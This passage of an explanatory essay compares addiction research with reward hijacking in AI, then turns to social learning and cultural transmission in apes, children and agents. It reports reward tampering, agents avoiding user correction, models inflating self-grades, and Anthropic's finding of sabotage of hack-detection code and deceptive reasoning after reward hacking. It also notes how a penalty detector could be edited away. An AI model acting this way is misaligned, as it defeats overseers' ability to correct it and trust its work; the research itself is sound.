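*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* presents newer results as refuting the idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. The experimenters stimulated the same tract continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks, and then gained weight while the current was still on. But these rats received the stimulation whatever they did, so they never had to give up a meal for it. The experiment shows that the current does not destroy appetite, but it does not contradict the older finding, in which starving rats were harmed by what they did to get the current.

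The rats' effort to get brain stimulation does not prove that they enjoyed it. Robert Heath's human patients, who could describe their feelings, did not always work hardest for the stimulation they found most pleasant. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson later separated motivation from pleasure in rats by recording the faces the animals make at pleasant and disgusting tastes. Drugs that altered dopamine changed how hard the rats worked for a reward but not their expressions, while drugs that altered opioid signals did change their expressions. Berridge and Robinson call the motivation "wanting" and the pleasure "liking". A hijacked animal may therefore be driven to repeat something it barely likes, and a program that learns from a reward signal can become fixed on that signal without enjoying it.

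### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Cocaine, nicotine and heroin all raise dopamine, directly or indirectly. In 2004, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what this would do to an animal that uses dopamine as its reward prediction error. Food produces an error only until the animal expects it. In the model, a drug adds a surge of dopamine that no expectation can remove. If nothing else follows the drug and the delay is too short to matter, the rule is:

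error = the larger of (reward − expected reward + surge) and (surge)

Suppose food and a drug each give a reward of 1, the drug adds a surge of 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Attempt | Food: error | Food: new expectation | Drug: error | Drug: new expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.938 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
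| 5 | 0.063 | 0.969 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.2 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 10.75 |

The expected value of food levels off at 1, but the expected value of the drug rises by 0.1 with every dose because the error can never fall below the surge. If the surge were just extra reward, the drug's expected value would level off at 1.2, slightly above that of food.

Redish used a surge of only 0.025 in his simulations, alongside a normal reward of 1, so the drug began as one attractive option among several and took over gradually, over hundreds of choices. Even then, the simulated agent could choose another reward over the drug if that reward was large enough. Redish thought this might explain why vouchers for staying off cocaine help some patients, and he predicted that they would help most early on. Drug-taking in the model also fell as the price rose, but only about half as steeply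 as the pursuit of natural rewards did.

He did not believe that a drug's value really grows without limit. In a variant where dopamine became 1% less effective with each dose, all values stayed finite and the simulated animals behaved in much the same way.

#### What the experiments found

The model predicts that an experienced animal will have two surges of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug. Experimenters have found both, though Aragona and colleagues located them in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum. Another of the model's predictions did not fit the behaviour of rats in a 2010 experiment. Marks and colleagues trained the rats on two levers that gave the same dose of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. According to the model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, since even a small dose produces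 a positive error.

Blocking provides a more direct test. If cocaine always produces a prediction error, a rat should learn about an added cue even when an earlier one already predicts the drug. Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found ordinary blocking, meaning that the earlier cue reduced learning about the added one.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* that cocaine was a poor choice of drug. It slows the removal of dopamine but tends to reduce the firing of the neurons that release it, whereas nicotine makes them fire in bursts. They gave 134 rats either food pellets or infusions of nicotine. For ten days, some rats received the reward together with a first cue, a light or a tone, and the others received the two separately. For the next four days, all the rats received the reward with a second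 cue. Finally, the rats could press a lever that switched the second cue on, or another lever that did nothing.

| Reward | Share of presses on the cue lever, first cue already predicted the reward | Share of presses on the cue lever, first cue did not |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | 0.57 | 0.55 |

With food, rats that already had a good predictor worked less for the second cue, an effect called blocking. With nicotine, the earlier training made no difference, as Redish had predicted. But neither nicotine group's share of presses for the second cue was reliably above 0.5, the share expected from random pressing, so the result would look the same if the rats had learned nothing about that cue. The seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue did reach 0.74, which is suggestive, but the sample is small.

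Most rats that take drugs in experiments, like most people who try them, cut back when the drug becomes harder to get, and only a minority lose control. Redish suggests that his model of addiction may describe that minority, while the others keep the drug in their bodies near a set level. How much rats seem to value cocaine also depends on the test. They will press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin, yet most of them take the saccharin when they can choose between the two. Redish thinks the two tests engage different decision systems, one habitual and one that plans, and that these systems value cocaine differently.

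#### Addiction without one runaway number

*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) offers a rival model, in which a person can believe that taking a drug is a mistake and still take it. In this model, the brain values an action at several levels, from an abstract plan such as getting the drug down to particular movements, and each level helps to train the one below. A drug adds a fixed bias at each step down. Suppose a drug brings a reward of 10 and a punishment of 16, so that the top level correctly values it at −6. With a bias of 4 at each step, the next levels value it at −2, 2 and 6, so the habits that control movement favour taking the drug even though the top level does not. Because each level settles at a finite value, the model can also accommodate blocking with drugs.

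Neither account explains addiction to something that puts no chemical into the brain. *Disordered gambling* raises this objection to Redish's 2004 model, which seems to imply that only drugs can be addictive. Redish and colleagues later proposed a different mechanism for gambling, in which a win raises the value of the bet, but a loss leads the gambler to decide that the situation was different, perhaps the wrong table or the wrong day. Losses therefore never reduce the value that wins created. Redish now treats addiction as a symptom with many possible causes, including false beliefs and a weak concern for the future. An engineer who removed one of these causes from a machine would still have to consider the others.

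#### A snake with a drug problem

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) applied Redish's idea to AI. They used Snake, a game in which the player steers a snake towards seeds and loses if it hits a wall or itself. Each seed lengthens the snake by one square, so the game gets harder. They added a "drug" that gave more points immediately but lengthened the snake by four or eight squares. Agents that trained with the drug ate slightly more drugs than seeds and scored lower than agents whose drug did nothing.

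The drug in this game only added extra reward, which learning can cancel, whereas the drug in Redish's model causes a permanent error. The difference between the numbers of drugs and seeds eaten was also too small to be significant. The paper derives a condition under which addiction must appear. On its 8-by-8 board, the drug would have to be worth more than 55 times as much as a seed, but the strongest drug tested was worth only six times as much. Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were probably stuck in a mediocre strategy and suggest that more exploration could have freed them.

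### Judging the future by present values

Most people never try heroin, even if they expect it to feel better than anything else in their lives. A person considering it imagines the life that would follow and judges it by their current values, such as love for their children or interest in their work. The fact that their future self would want more heroin counts for little. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines a man leading a long project to prevent nuclear war who is offered a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because, once content, he would abandon the project. Olds and Milner's rat had no such choice, because the experimenters gave it the first pulses and it could not have known how the pulses would change what it wanted.

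Planning protects people only while their present values are steady, and humans and other animals discount the future in a way that can reverse their preferences. In the usual formula, the value of a reward is its size divided by (1 + k × delay), where k measures impatience. For example, a smoker with k = 1 per day might choose between a cigarette worth 5 and better health worth 10 that arrives five days after the cigarette. Ten days before the cigarette is available, it is worth 5/11, or 0.45, and the health is worth 10/16, or 0.63, so the smoker plans to abstain. When the cigarette is in hand, it is worth 5 and the health only 1.7, so the preference reverses. Engineers normally use discounting that multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction for each step of delay, which never produces this reversal. A machine that discounts this way might therefore keep such a resolution better than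 a person.

Planning can also lead to addiction, as in Redish's example of a teenager who takes up smoking because he wrongly thinks it will attract girls. People can still plan after they become addicted. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, accept that people can do little to alter their dopamine system directly, but distinguish this from being unable to control what they do.

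### When an agent has reason to tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) make the same point about machines formally in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They say that an agent has an incentive to cause something if it can do so and if that would increase the quantity it is maximising. Whether an agent has an incentive to alter its reward function therefore depends on how it scores its plans.

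Their example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is:

reward = a × (diamonds in the area) + b × (rocks in the area)

The user wants diamonds, so a should be +1 and b should be −1. The function mistakenly starts with the signs reversed. Visiting the user corrects them, but the agent can also change a and b itself by standing on two special squares.

If one diamond and two rocks are within reach, an agent that maximises the reward it will receive does best by setting the rewards for diamonds and rocks to +1 and collecting everything, for a reward of 3 at each step. An agent that scores plans with its present reward function, which gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond, scores the same outcome at only 2 − 1 = 1. Leaving the function alone and collecting only rocks scores 2, so this agent has no incentive to change it, just as a person who judges heroin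 by their present values has no reason to take it.

The agent does have a reason to avoid the user. If the user corrects its reward function, the agent will later collect the diamond and remove the rocks, which is a bad outcome under its present function. Everitt and colleagues compare several ways to deal with this problem.

| How the agent scores plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | Changes its function and collects rocks and diamonds |
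| By its present function, foreseeing that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present function, as if that function would also guide its later actions | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds once corrected |
| By its best estimate of what the user wants | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

People mostly resemble the agent that avoids the user. They protect their values from drugs and from anyone who might improve those values. A designer has to choose between a machine that guards its reward function against accidents and one that lets people change that function.

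The more cooperative designs also have weaknesses. An agent designed to learn what the user wants might interrogate the user by force. The proofs for agents that use their current reward function assume that the function has no direct effect on the world. This assumption fails if, for example, other agents can inspect the function and will cooperate only with certain kinds of agent. An agent that leaves its reward function alone can still feed it false information, for example by holding a picture of a diamond up to the camera. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that needs its own solution.

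In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner questions whether trained agents maximise reward. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it, which need not produce an agent that wants reward. An agent rewarded for collecting diamonds may come to want diamonds. If it never tampers with its reward during training, nothing has strengthened the habit of tampering, and an agent that wants diamonds would have no reason to start.

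If Turner is right, agents produced by real training are more like a planner that judges plans by its present values than one that changes its reward function to get as much reward as possible. This protection against reward hijacking is strongest before an agent first tampers with its reward. An agent that tampers once, by accident or out of curiosity, receives a large reward, which by Turner's account strengthens whatever led to it.

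### Too much updating or too little

Byrnes thinks continued learning erodes this protection. In the brain-like AGI he expects, one process updates beliefs and another updates desires. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes what someone believes but not what they want, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it creates a new desire. The second process makes desires match the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. For example, if people's approval is part of the reward, a powerful machine might eventually learn to force people to approve by kidnapping their families. Byrnes compares this pressure to a river flowing towards the sea, and expects it to get around most obstacles.

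A designer could stop updating the machine's desires at some point but let its beliefs keep changing. Byrnes has considered a version in which engineers find the concept of human flourishing inside the machine, attach a very strong desire to it, and prevent any other desire from growing as strong. The machine might also protect its own desires by avoiding tempting situations, as a person avoids cigarettes, or by editing its own code, which is far easier for a program than brain surgery is for a person. Such protection helps if the desires are good but prevents anyone from correcting bad ones.

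Stopping early does not guarantee that a machine learns the right desire first. It could learn "don't mislead people" or "don't get caught misleading people". Byrnes expects it to learn the worse version first, because people show annoyance only when they catch a deception.

A frozen desire also has to apply to situations nobody foresaw. Suppose a machine wants to help people and meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist. Persuading him to leave his faith fits some meanings of "help" and conflicts with others. Byrnes argues that human flourishing seems clear to people mainly because they can always check it against their feelings about what is good, and that a machine without those feelings could settle such cases almost at random.

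A reader of the essay objected that language models such as Claude already reason sensibly about strange cases using moral ideas learned from human culture, and that much of human morality comes from culture too. Byrnes replied that science fiction on the internet covers most of the strange cases people think to ask about. He expects harder cases, which nobody can yet test a model on, to come from new technology and to be as remote from today's writing as the present is from ancient Egypt.

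Byrnes sees human compassion as a partial model for handling the dilemma, though he does not offer a solution. In his theory, the brain learns to recognise another person's suffering while people are present and stops updating that lesson when they are absent, so most people don't gradually learn that harming absent friends is safe. A designer who copied this would need to specify when each desire may change without knowing in advance which situations the machine will meet.

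#### The Era of Experience

The dilemma bears on a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, who had earlier defended single-number rewards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions and much less from human text. Its rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as exam results or heart rate. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a neural network would combine their heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination. Silver and Sutton think this makes mistakes correctable, because signs of human concern would change a paperclip-making machine's reward long before it used up the planet.

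Byrnes replied that a machine can influence feedback as well as earn it. If smiles and complaints count towards the reward, a powerful enough machine can raise its score by forcing people to smile more and complain less, or by altering them so that they do. He challenged anyone to write a reward function for human well-being, and offered to describe how a machine would exploit it.

Silver and Sutton's correction works while the machine is too weak to control who complains. If a fitness assistant earned reward by having its user strap the step counter to a dog, the annoyed user would change the reward. But the longer the machine trains, the better its desires fit the whole reward process, including the part that depends on the user's mood. Freezing its desires early would fix them on more steps and a lower heart rate, which are poor substitutes for health. The rocks and diamonds example suggests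 that the proposal lacks a reason for the machine to let humans keep correcting it.

### Biology's partial defences

Animals have several protections against hijacking, each of which stops only some kinds. The most obvious is having many drives. Rats that could choose between saccharin and cocaine mostly chose saccharin, and money can draw people away from cocaine. A designer could give a machine several separate rewards so that a flaw in one would not control all its behavior. This would help against something that imitates one reward, as saccharin imitates sugar, but not against an electrode, which acts after the drives have fed into a common signal. A machine that could edit its total reward would similarly bypass the separate rewards.

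Satiety limits how much of any one thing an animal wants. This holds to some extent even for drugs, since rats often press a lever for cocaine only when the level in their bodies falls, and press less often when each dose is larger. Capping an artificial agent's reward may not be enough to prevent hijacking, as Africa and Ting's proof shows. If the highest possible reward is 1 and the intended task yields at most 0.9, an agent that can always set its reward to 1 gains at least 0.1 by doing so at the first step, and loses nothing later. The incentive disappears only if the intended task can also yield the maximum reward, as it can in the model of set levels for food and water.

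The body also adapts to large amounts of dopamine or opioids by becoming less sensitive to them. This limits the effect of each dose, but it can make life without the drug feel worse, which is another reason to take it. Designing a machine's rewards to shrink when they become too frequent could create the same problem.

Disgust can make an animal reject a substance before it does much harm, and rats that become ill after eating something avoid it later. A designer could similarly add a strong penalty for particular acts, such as writing to the file that stores the reward. The penalty would cover only acts that its detector recognised, and a machine that edited the detector first would avoid the penalty.

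Natural selection removes animals whose hijacked drives leave them with fewer descendants. It acts over many generations, so it has had little time to respond to heroin. Developers can discard a hijacked model at once if their tests detect the hijacking.

Perhaps the most useful defence is that an animal cannot easily reach its own reward circuits, which lie deep inside its skull. Engineers can imitate this by running the reward code on a separate computer that the agent has no permission to change. They would have to maintain that barrier against an agent that may be better than they are at finding software flaws.

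### Reward hacking in language models

Many developers now ask language models to judge their own answers or those of other models, which gives a model some influence over its reward. Africa and Ting tested what happens when a model controls its reward completely. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries of news stories. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the first condition, an outside measure set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

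When the grade Llama gave its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the summaries' quality score stayed near 0.05. With an outside reward, both were about 0.20. Grades exceeded quality by 0.92 on summaries but by only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn to do a task while also learning to inflate its grades.

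Overconfidence explains much of the inflation. When the grades had no effect, they still exceeded the quality of the summaries by 0.55, leaving about 0.37 attributable to the reward. The quality score measured word overlap with a reference summary, so a decent summary in different wording could score low. The experiment gave the models a direct way to set their own reward, so it does not show whether a model would look for one. Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models, which could inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

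*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a study by Anthropic, used a much more realistic setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, partly by training it on documents that described them. One trick was to end the test program early with an exit code that indicates success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models and that could be cheated in these ways.

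The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning showed an intention to deceive in about half of the responses. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in tasks where it acted on its own.

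One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The reward for cheating was the same with and without this instruction, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a model that cheats against instructions learns to be the kind of agent that breaks rules, while a model with permission learns only a way to pass tests. This supports Turner's view that rewards can shape an agent's character in ways that were not themselves rewarded. The researchers had supplied the tricks and chosen tasks where the tricks worked, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in normal training.

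Pressure during a task can also affect whether a model cheats. If desperation makes a model more likely to cheat, as the 2026 Anthropic study found, developers who respond only by making the tests harder to pass could cause more cheating.

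## Social learning and accumulated culture

The model that learned to cheat in Anthropic's experiment got its tricks from documents people had written. Learning from others saves time and reduces danger, but it spreads mistakes and bad habits as well as skills.

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of social learning. Suppose a girl watches her aunt crack a walnut with a hammer. If the girl copies the movements, including the grip, she is imitating. If she notices only that the shell broke and cracks her own nut in a door hinge, she is emulating, which means copying the result with her own method. To teach, the aunt has to change what she does so that the girl learns, for example by slowing down.

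Emulation works when the learner can see how an action produced its result. Imitation can also pass on methods that nobody involved understands. This ability matters for cumulative culture, which is knowledge that grows over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

### Children and apes

*Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on a long series of tests. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food or choosing a suitable tool. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution the experimenter had just shown. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical tests right. On the social tests, the children scored about 74% and each ape species about 35%.

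Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a group and learning from it, not simply more general intelligence. On this view, young children acquire much of their later ability through these skills. Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that all the experimenters were human, so the children were learning from their own species and the apes were not. This could explain part of the gap on the social tests. It is harder to explain why the two-year-olds had no lead on the physical tests, since they would soon overtake chimpanzees at almost everything.

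In a 2005 study, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing, and then used the stick through a door in the front to reach the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both steps. When it was transparent, so that they could see the stick hit a barrier, they mostly skipped the first step. The children kept copying it even when they could see that it was useless.

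The children's behaviour would serve them better than the chimpanzees' with a technique like the preparation of bitter cassava, even though the chimpanzees' seems more intelligent. Bitter cassava is a root containing compounds that release cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave part of it to stand for two days before baking. Because boiling alone removes the bitter taste and the poisoning can take years to appear, a cook who tested each step would conclude that most of them were unnecessary.

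### Whom to copy

A learner also needs some way to choose whom to copy. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) reports that researchers have described at least 26 rules for doing so. Three come up repeatedly. Someone new to a fishing harbour could use the bait that most boats use (copying the majority), the bait of the boat with the largest catch (copying success), or the bait of the skipper whom the others watch and ask for advice (copying prestige).

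Prestige is useful when success is hard to observe, because learners can use other people's attention as a clue to who is skilled. It can arise quickly. In the experiment in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, groups answered 100 quiz questions and members could copy one another. Twenty groups had some information about success, and in 16 of them one member was copied more than ten times. Most participants copied rarely or never, but in the groups with information about success, those who copied more scored higher. Prestige can also mislead learners when it comes from an unrelated trait, such as a skipper's fine singing voice.

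Chimpanzees have at least a weak tendency to copy others who are doing better. Van Leeuwen and Call (2016), in *Conservatism and “copy-if-better” in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, trained chimpanzees to exchange one kind of token for food and then let them watch another chimpanzee exchange a different kind. Most kept to the token they knew, but they were more likely to switch if the other chimpanzee was getting better food.

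According to the cultural drive hypothesis, which the biochemist Allan Wilson proposed in the 1980s, copying helped to enlarge the brains of some animals. When a useful invention spreads through a group, the animals that copy it most accurately benefit most, so selection favours brains that are better at copying. Animals with such brains may also invent more, which gives the group more to copy. In 2002 Simon Reader and Kevin Laland found that primate species with larger brains had more reported cases of both invention and social learning. That fits the hypothesis, but fruit-eating primates also tend to have larger brains than leaf-eaters, so the demands of finding food may explain some of the pattern.

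In simulations reported in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026), selection for social learners was strongest when learners had a middling capacity to represent their environment, and it weakened as capacity rose further. If brains behave similarly, the feedback loop would drive their growth more slowly as they got larger, unless the world the animals had to learn about also became more complicated. Human culture may have added that complexity.

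### When copying pays

The obvious explanation for the success of culture is that copying is cheap. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that cheapness is not enough. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10. An animal can always find it alone at a cost of 4, which leaves 6. Copying costs nothing, but the world changes, and an animal that copies another copier may pick up something out of date. Let the payoff from copying therefore fall as more animals copy:

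payoff from copying = 10 × (1 − share who copy)

| Share who copy | Payoff from copying | Payoff from learning alone | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 20% | 8 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 40% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 4 | 6 | 4.8 |

The group does best when 20% copy, but a copier then gets 8 and a learner only 6, so copying continues to spread. It stops spreading at 40%, where a copier gets 10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6, the same as a learner, and neither gains by switching. This is Rogers's paradox, in which copying spreads because it benefits the copier but leaves the group's average at 6, the same as before anyone copied.

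*Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* compares what happens beyond that point to a wildebeest herd stampeding because one nervous animal jumped. Each individual that copies adds weight to the same information without checking it.

According to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, the paradox remains even when the population has age groups and the young can learn from the old. Culture raises average fitness only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed one strategy that does this, critical social learning, in which the learner copies first, checks whether the behaviour works, and learns alone only if it does not.

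Suppose every animal copies a behaviour, checks whether it works, and learns alone if it doesn't. If one copied behaviour in four is out of date, three quarters of the animals get a payoff of 10. The rest get 6, because learning alone takes 4 off their payoff. The average is 9, or 8 if checking lowers every animal's payoff by 1. The number of copiers no longer matters, because every animal ends up with a behaviour that works and is a good model for the next one. In this example, the strategy beats learning alone as long as checking lowers the payoff by less than 3.

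Critical learning depends on timely feedback, so it would fail for cassava, where the food tastes fine and the damage comes years later.

#### The strategy tournaments

Luke Rendell, Laland and colleagues tested the value of copying in 2010 with a computer tournament that had a €10,000 prize. Each of the 104 entries was a set of rules for an agent in a simulated world with a hundred possible behaviours, whose payoffs changed over time. In each round an agent could try a new behaviour at random, observe what another agent was doing, or use a behaviour it already knew and collect the payoff.

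The winning entry, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, learned almost entirely by observing, although many of the organisers' colleagues would have bet on a mixture of invention and copying. It was selective mainly about time, stopping to learn when its payoffs had dropped and giving less weight to old information in a world that changed quickly. It did not need a clever rule for choosing whom to copy, because agents mostly perform the best behaviour they know, so they had already selected the behaviours it could observe.

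A later tournament, described in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024), raised the prize to €25,000 and let agents improve behaviours as well as find them, so that improvements could build up. Blind copying did well when many agents had improved a behaviour. This supports the way the children copied in Horner and Whiten's experiment, because the more work a group has already put into a technique, the less likely a single learner is to improve it by leaving steps out.

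Culture accumulates only if some individuals improve on what they copy. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* analysed programming contests in which everyone could see and reuse each other's entries. Competitors who always copied or always invented did poorly. The best ones borrowed from the current leader and added their own ideas.

### Intelligence from many agents

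Some AI researchers think machines will need something like culture to keep improving. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) begins by arguing that machines must generate new data. A program trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. A reinforcement learner generates new data by acting, but in a small, unchanging world it soon settles into a routine and sees nothing new.

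Other agents keep changing the problems a learner faces. A chess beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win, and so would never get a reward to learn from. A program that plays against a copy of itself always has an opponent at its own level, and each improvement on one side creates a new problem for the other. Evolution has similar arms races, such as the one between cheetahs and gazelles. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues hope for "compounding innovation", in which each advance produces the data needed for the next.

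They admit that no single mechanism has achieved this. Players in two-sided games eventually cycle through strategies, each of which beats one rival and loses to another. Imitation spreads only what some member of the group can already do, and if it takes less effort than invention, it can replace invention, which is Rogers's problem again. They think a system would have to combine competition, lasting relationships and language, as human societies do.

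Progress since then has weakened the premise a little. Language models have learned to solve open problems in mathematics partly by practicing on tasks that a computer can check, and this checking can supply new data without a society of agents. The argument is stronger for subjects where a computer can't check the answers, because other people's reactions are often the only test available.

When cells joined to form bodies, and insects to form colonies, the members became simpler and more dependent on the group. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that clever members are useful to a group but hard to control, as with cancer cells in a body. Human societies are unusual because people move between groups and keep their general abilities.

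Google DeepMind's new institute took the idea further in September 2026. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) propose that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more than any one model, and they compare this with the origin of multicellular life. The governance adviser Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, concludes from their essay that if the ability comes from how people have connected the models, someone has to be accountable for the connections, and asking whether each model is safe becomes less useful.

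### Machines that learn from a demonstrator

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, built agents that learn by copying within a single short episode. The agents moved around a simulated landscape and earned a point for each coloured sphere they entered in the right order. The order changed every time, and nobody told the agents what it was. With five spheres, an agent that guessed had a one in twelve chance of choosing a correct order. Sometimes an expert program, given the correct order, was there for them to copy.

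The team measured how much an agent had learned from the expert, as opposed to merely following it around:

transmission = ½ × (score with the expert throughout − score alone) / expert's score + ½ × (score with the expert for the first half − score alone) / expert's score

Suppose an expert scores 20 and an agent scores 0 alone. If the agent follows the expert perfectly but forgets everything when the expert leaves, it scores 20 when the expert stays throughout and 10 when the expert leaves halfway. The average of these two scores, divided by the expert's score, is 0.75. If the agent remembers what it learned, it scores 20 both times, and the result is 1.

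During training, agents first wandered, then learned to follow the expert, and then learned to remember the route after the expert had gone. In the simplest worlds, they eventually worked out the correct order of the spheres without the expert, by experiment, and completed the route more efficiently than the expert did. An agent trained without an expert learned only to avoid the spheres, because it lost points for wrong guesses.

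The agents were not directly rewarded for copying. They learned to copy because it earned them points, but only when they had a memory, an expert that came and went, and extra training that made them keep track of where the expert was. Babies' inborn attention to faces may serve the same purpose as this extra training. For harder landscapes, the tasks also had to become more difficult as the agents improved.

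Bhoopchand and colleagues then had the expert demonstrate a wrong order. The agent followed it, lost points, and kept repeating it after the expert left. The agent had trained almost entirely with good experts, so it had little chance to learn when not to follow one.

#### Gains across generations

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, trained agents with less reliable teachers and let knowledge build up across generations. In one task, an agent had to guess a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct digit and losing one for each mistake. Each new generation could watch the best agent of the previous one, but less and less often over their lives, until they had to guess without help.

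Later generations outperformed both earlier ones and a single agent with the same total experience. When each generation trained a new network from scratch, the second generation already outperformed a lone learner that had trained for as long as five generations. Long training can fix a network in its early behavior, while a new network starts without that behavior and can still observe a good example.

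The teachers used in training worked best when they made some mistakes. Students relied on teachers that were nearly always right and explored too little to add anything, while they never learned to use teachers that were mostly wrong. The tasks were small puzzles, and the experimenters chose the best agent in each generation for others to copy, so the agents did not have to make that choice themselves.

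#### A useful silly rule

Groups also pass on rules, some of which seem pointless. Raphael Köster and colleagues studied this in 2022 with simulated agents that foraged for berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm came so long after eating that agents were slow to connect the two. They learned to avoid this berry much better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished anyone who did.

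The researchers then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. This "silly rule" deprived the agents of food, yet the group did better overall because the extra violations gave agents more practice at punishing. Once punishment was reliable, others learned to comply, so the important taboo worked sooner. The researchers had built the taboos into the world, so the result does not show that agents would invent useful rules. A group that is good at enforcement would also enforce a harmful rule just as well.

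Culture can now also pass from machines to people. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026), 1,155 people worked on puzzles in which the best route began with losses and later led to links worth 400 points. People dislike losses and rarely found this strategy themselves, but they learned it easily from a machine and passed it on to other people.

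### Do people copy because it is rewarding?

Bhoopchand and colleagues' agents copied because copying earned points. Steven Byrnes thinks human copying also depends on reward, though the reward is often social. In his view, the brain has no process that turns what people see directly into what they do. A teenager picks up a phrase from a friend she admires because she wants to sound like that friend, and she may avoid the same phrase if she hears it from someone she despises.

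*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* supports part of this. It explains several of the copying rules with one general process, in which people learn from experience which features of those they could copy predict a good result. If copying high scorers regularly brings good results, people learn to do it, and the same process can teach them to follow a majority. Evolution would then not have needed to supply each rule separately. But the paper's explanation concerns the rewards that copied behaviour brings, whereas Byrnes's teenager enjoys the resemblance itself.

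Children's copying of useless steps is harder to explain. In 2007 Derek Lyons and colleagues praised children for pointing out silly, unnecessary actions and told them not to copy any. The children still copied such actions when they opened a puzzle box, even when they believed the experiment was over. Wanting to please the adult does not explain this well. The children may have assumed that an adult who acted so deliberately must have had a reason, and a mistaken belief about the box would be enough to produce the behaviour without any special reward for copying.

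Language models learn from people very differently than humans do. Pretraining makes a model imitate its training text whether the writer was wise or foolish, and this imitation does not require a desire to resemble anyone. A person, by contrast, can read many confessions by swindlers without becoming more inclined to swindle.

A language model acquires human habits, including polite and considerate ones, without the drives that produced them in people. If Byrnes is right, though, a brain-like AGI raised among kind people would learn to predict kindness very accurately but would copy it only if its reward function made that attractive.

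Language models also copy from the text they are currently processing, so an example in that text can change what they do next.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, so this second kind of copying can spread bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if its code produced the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

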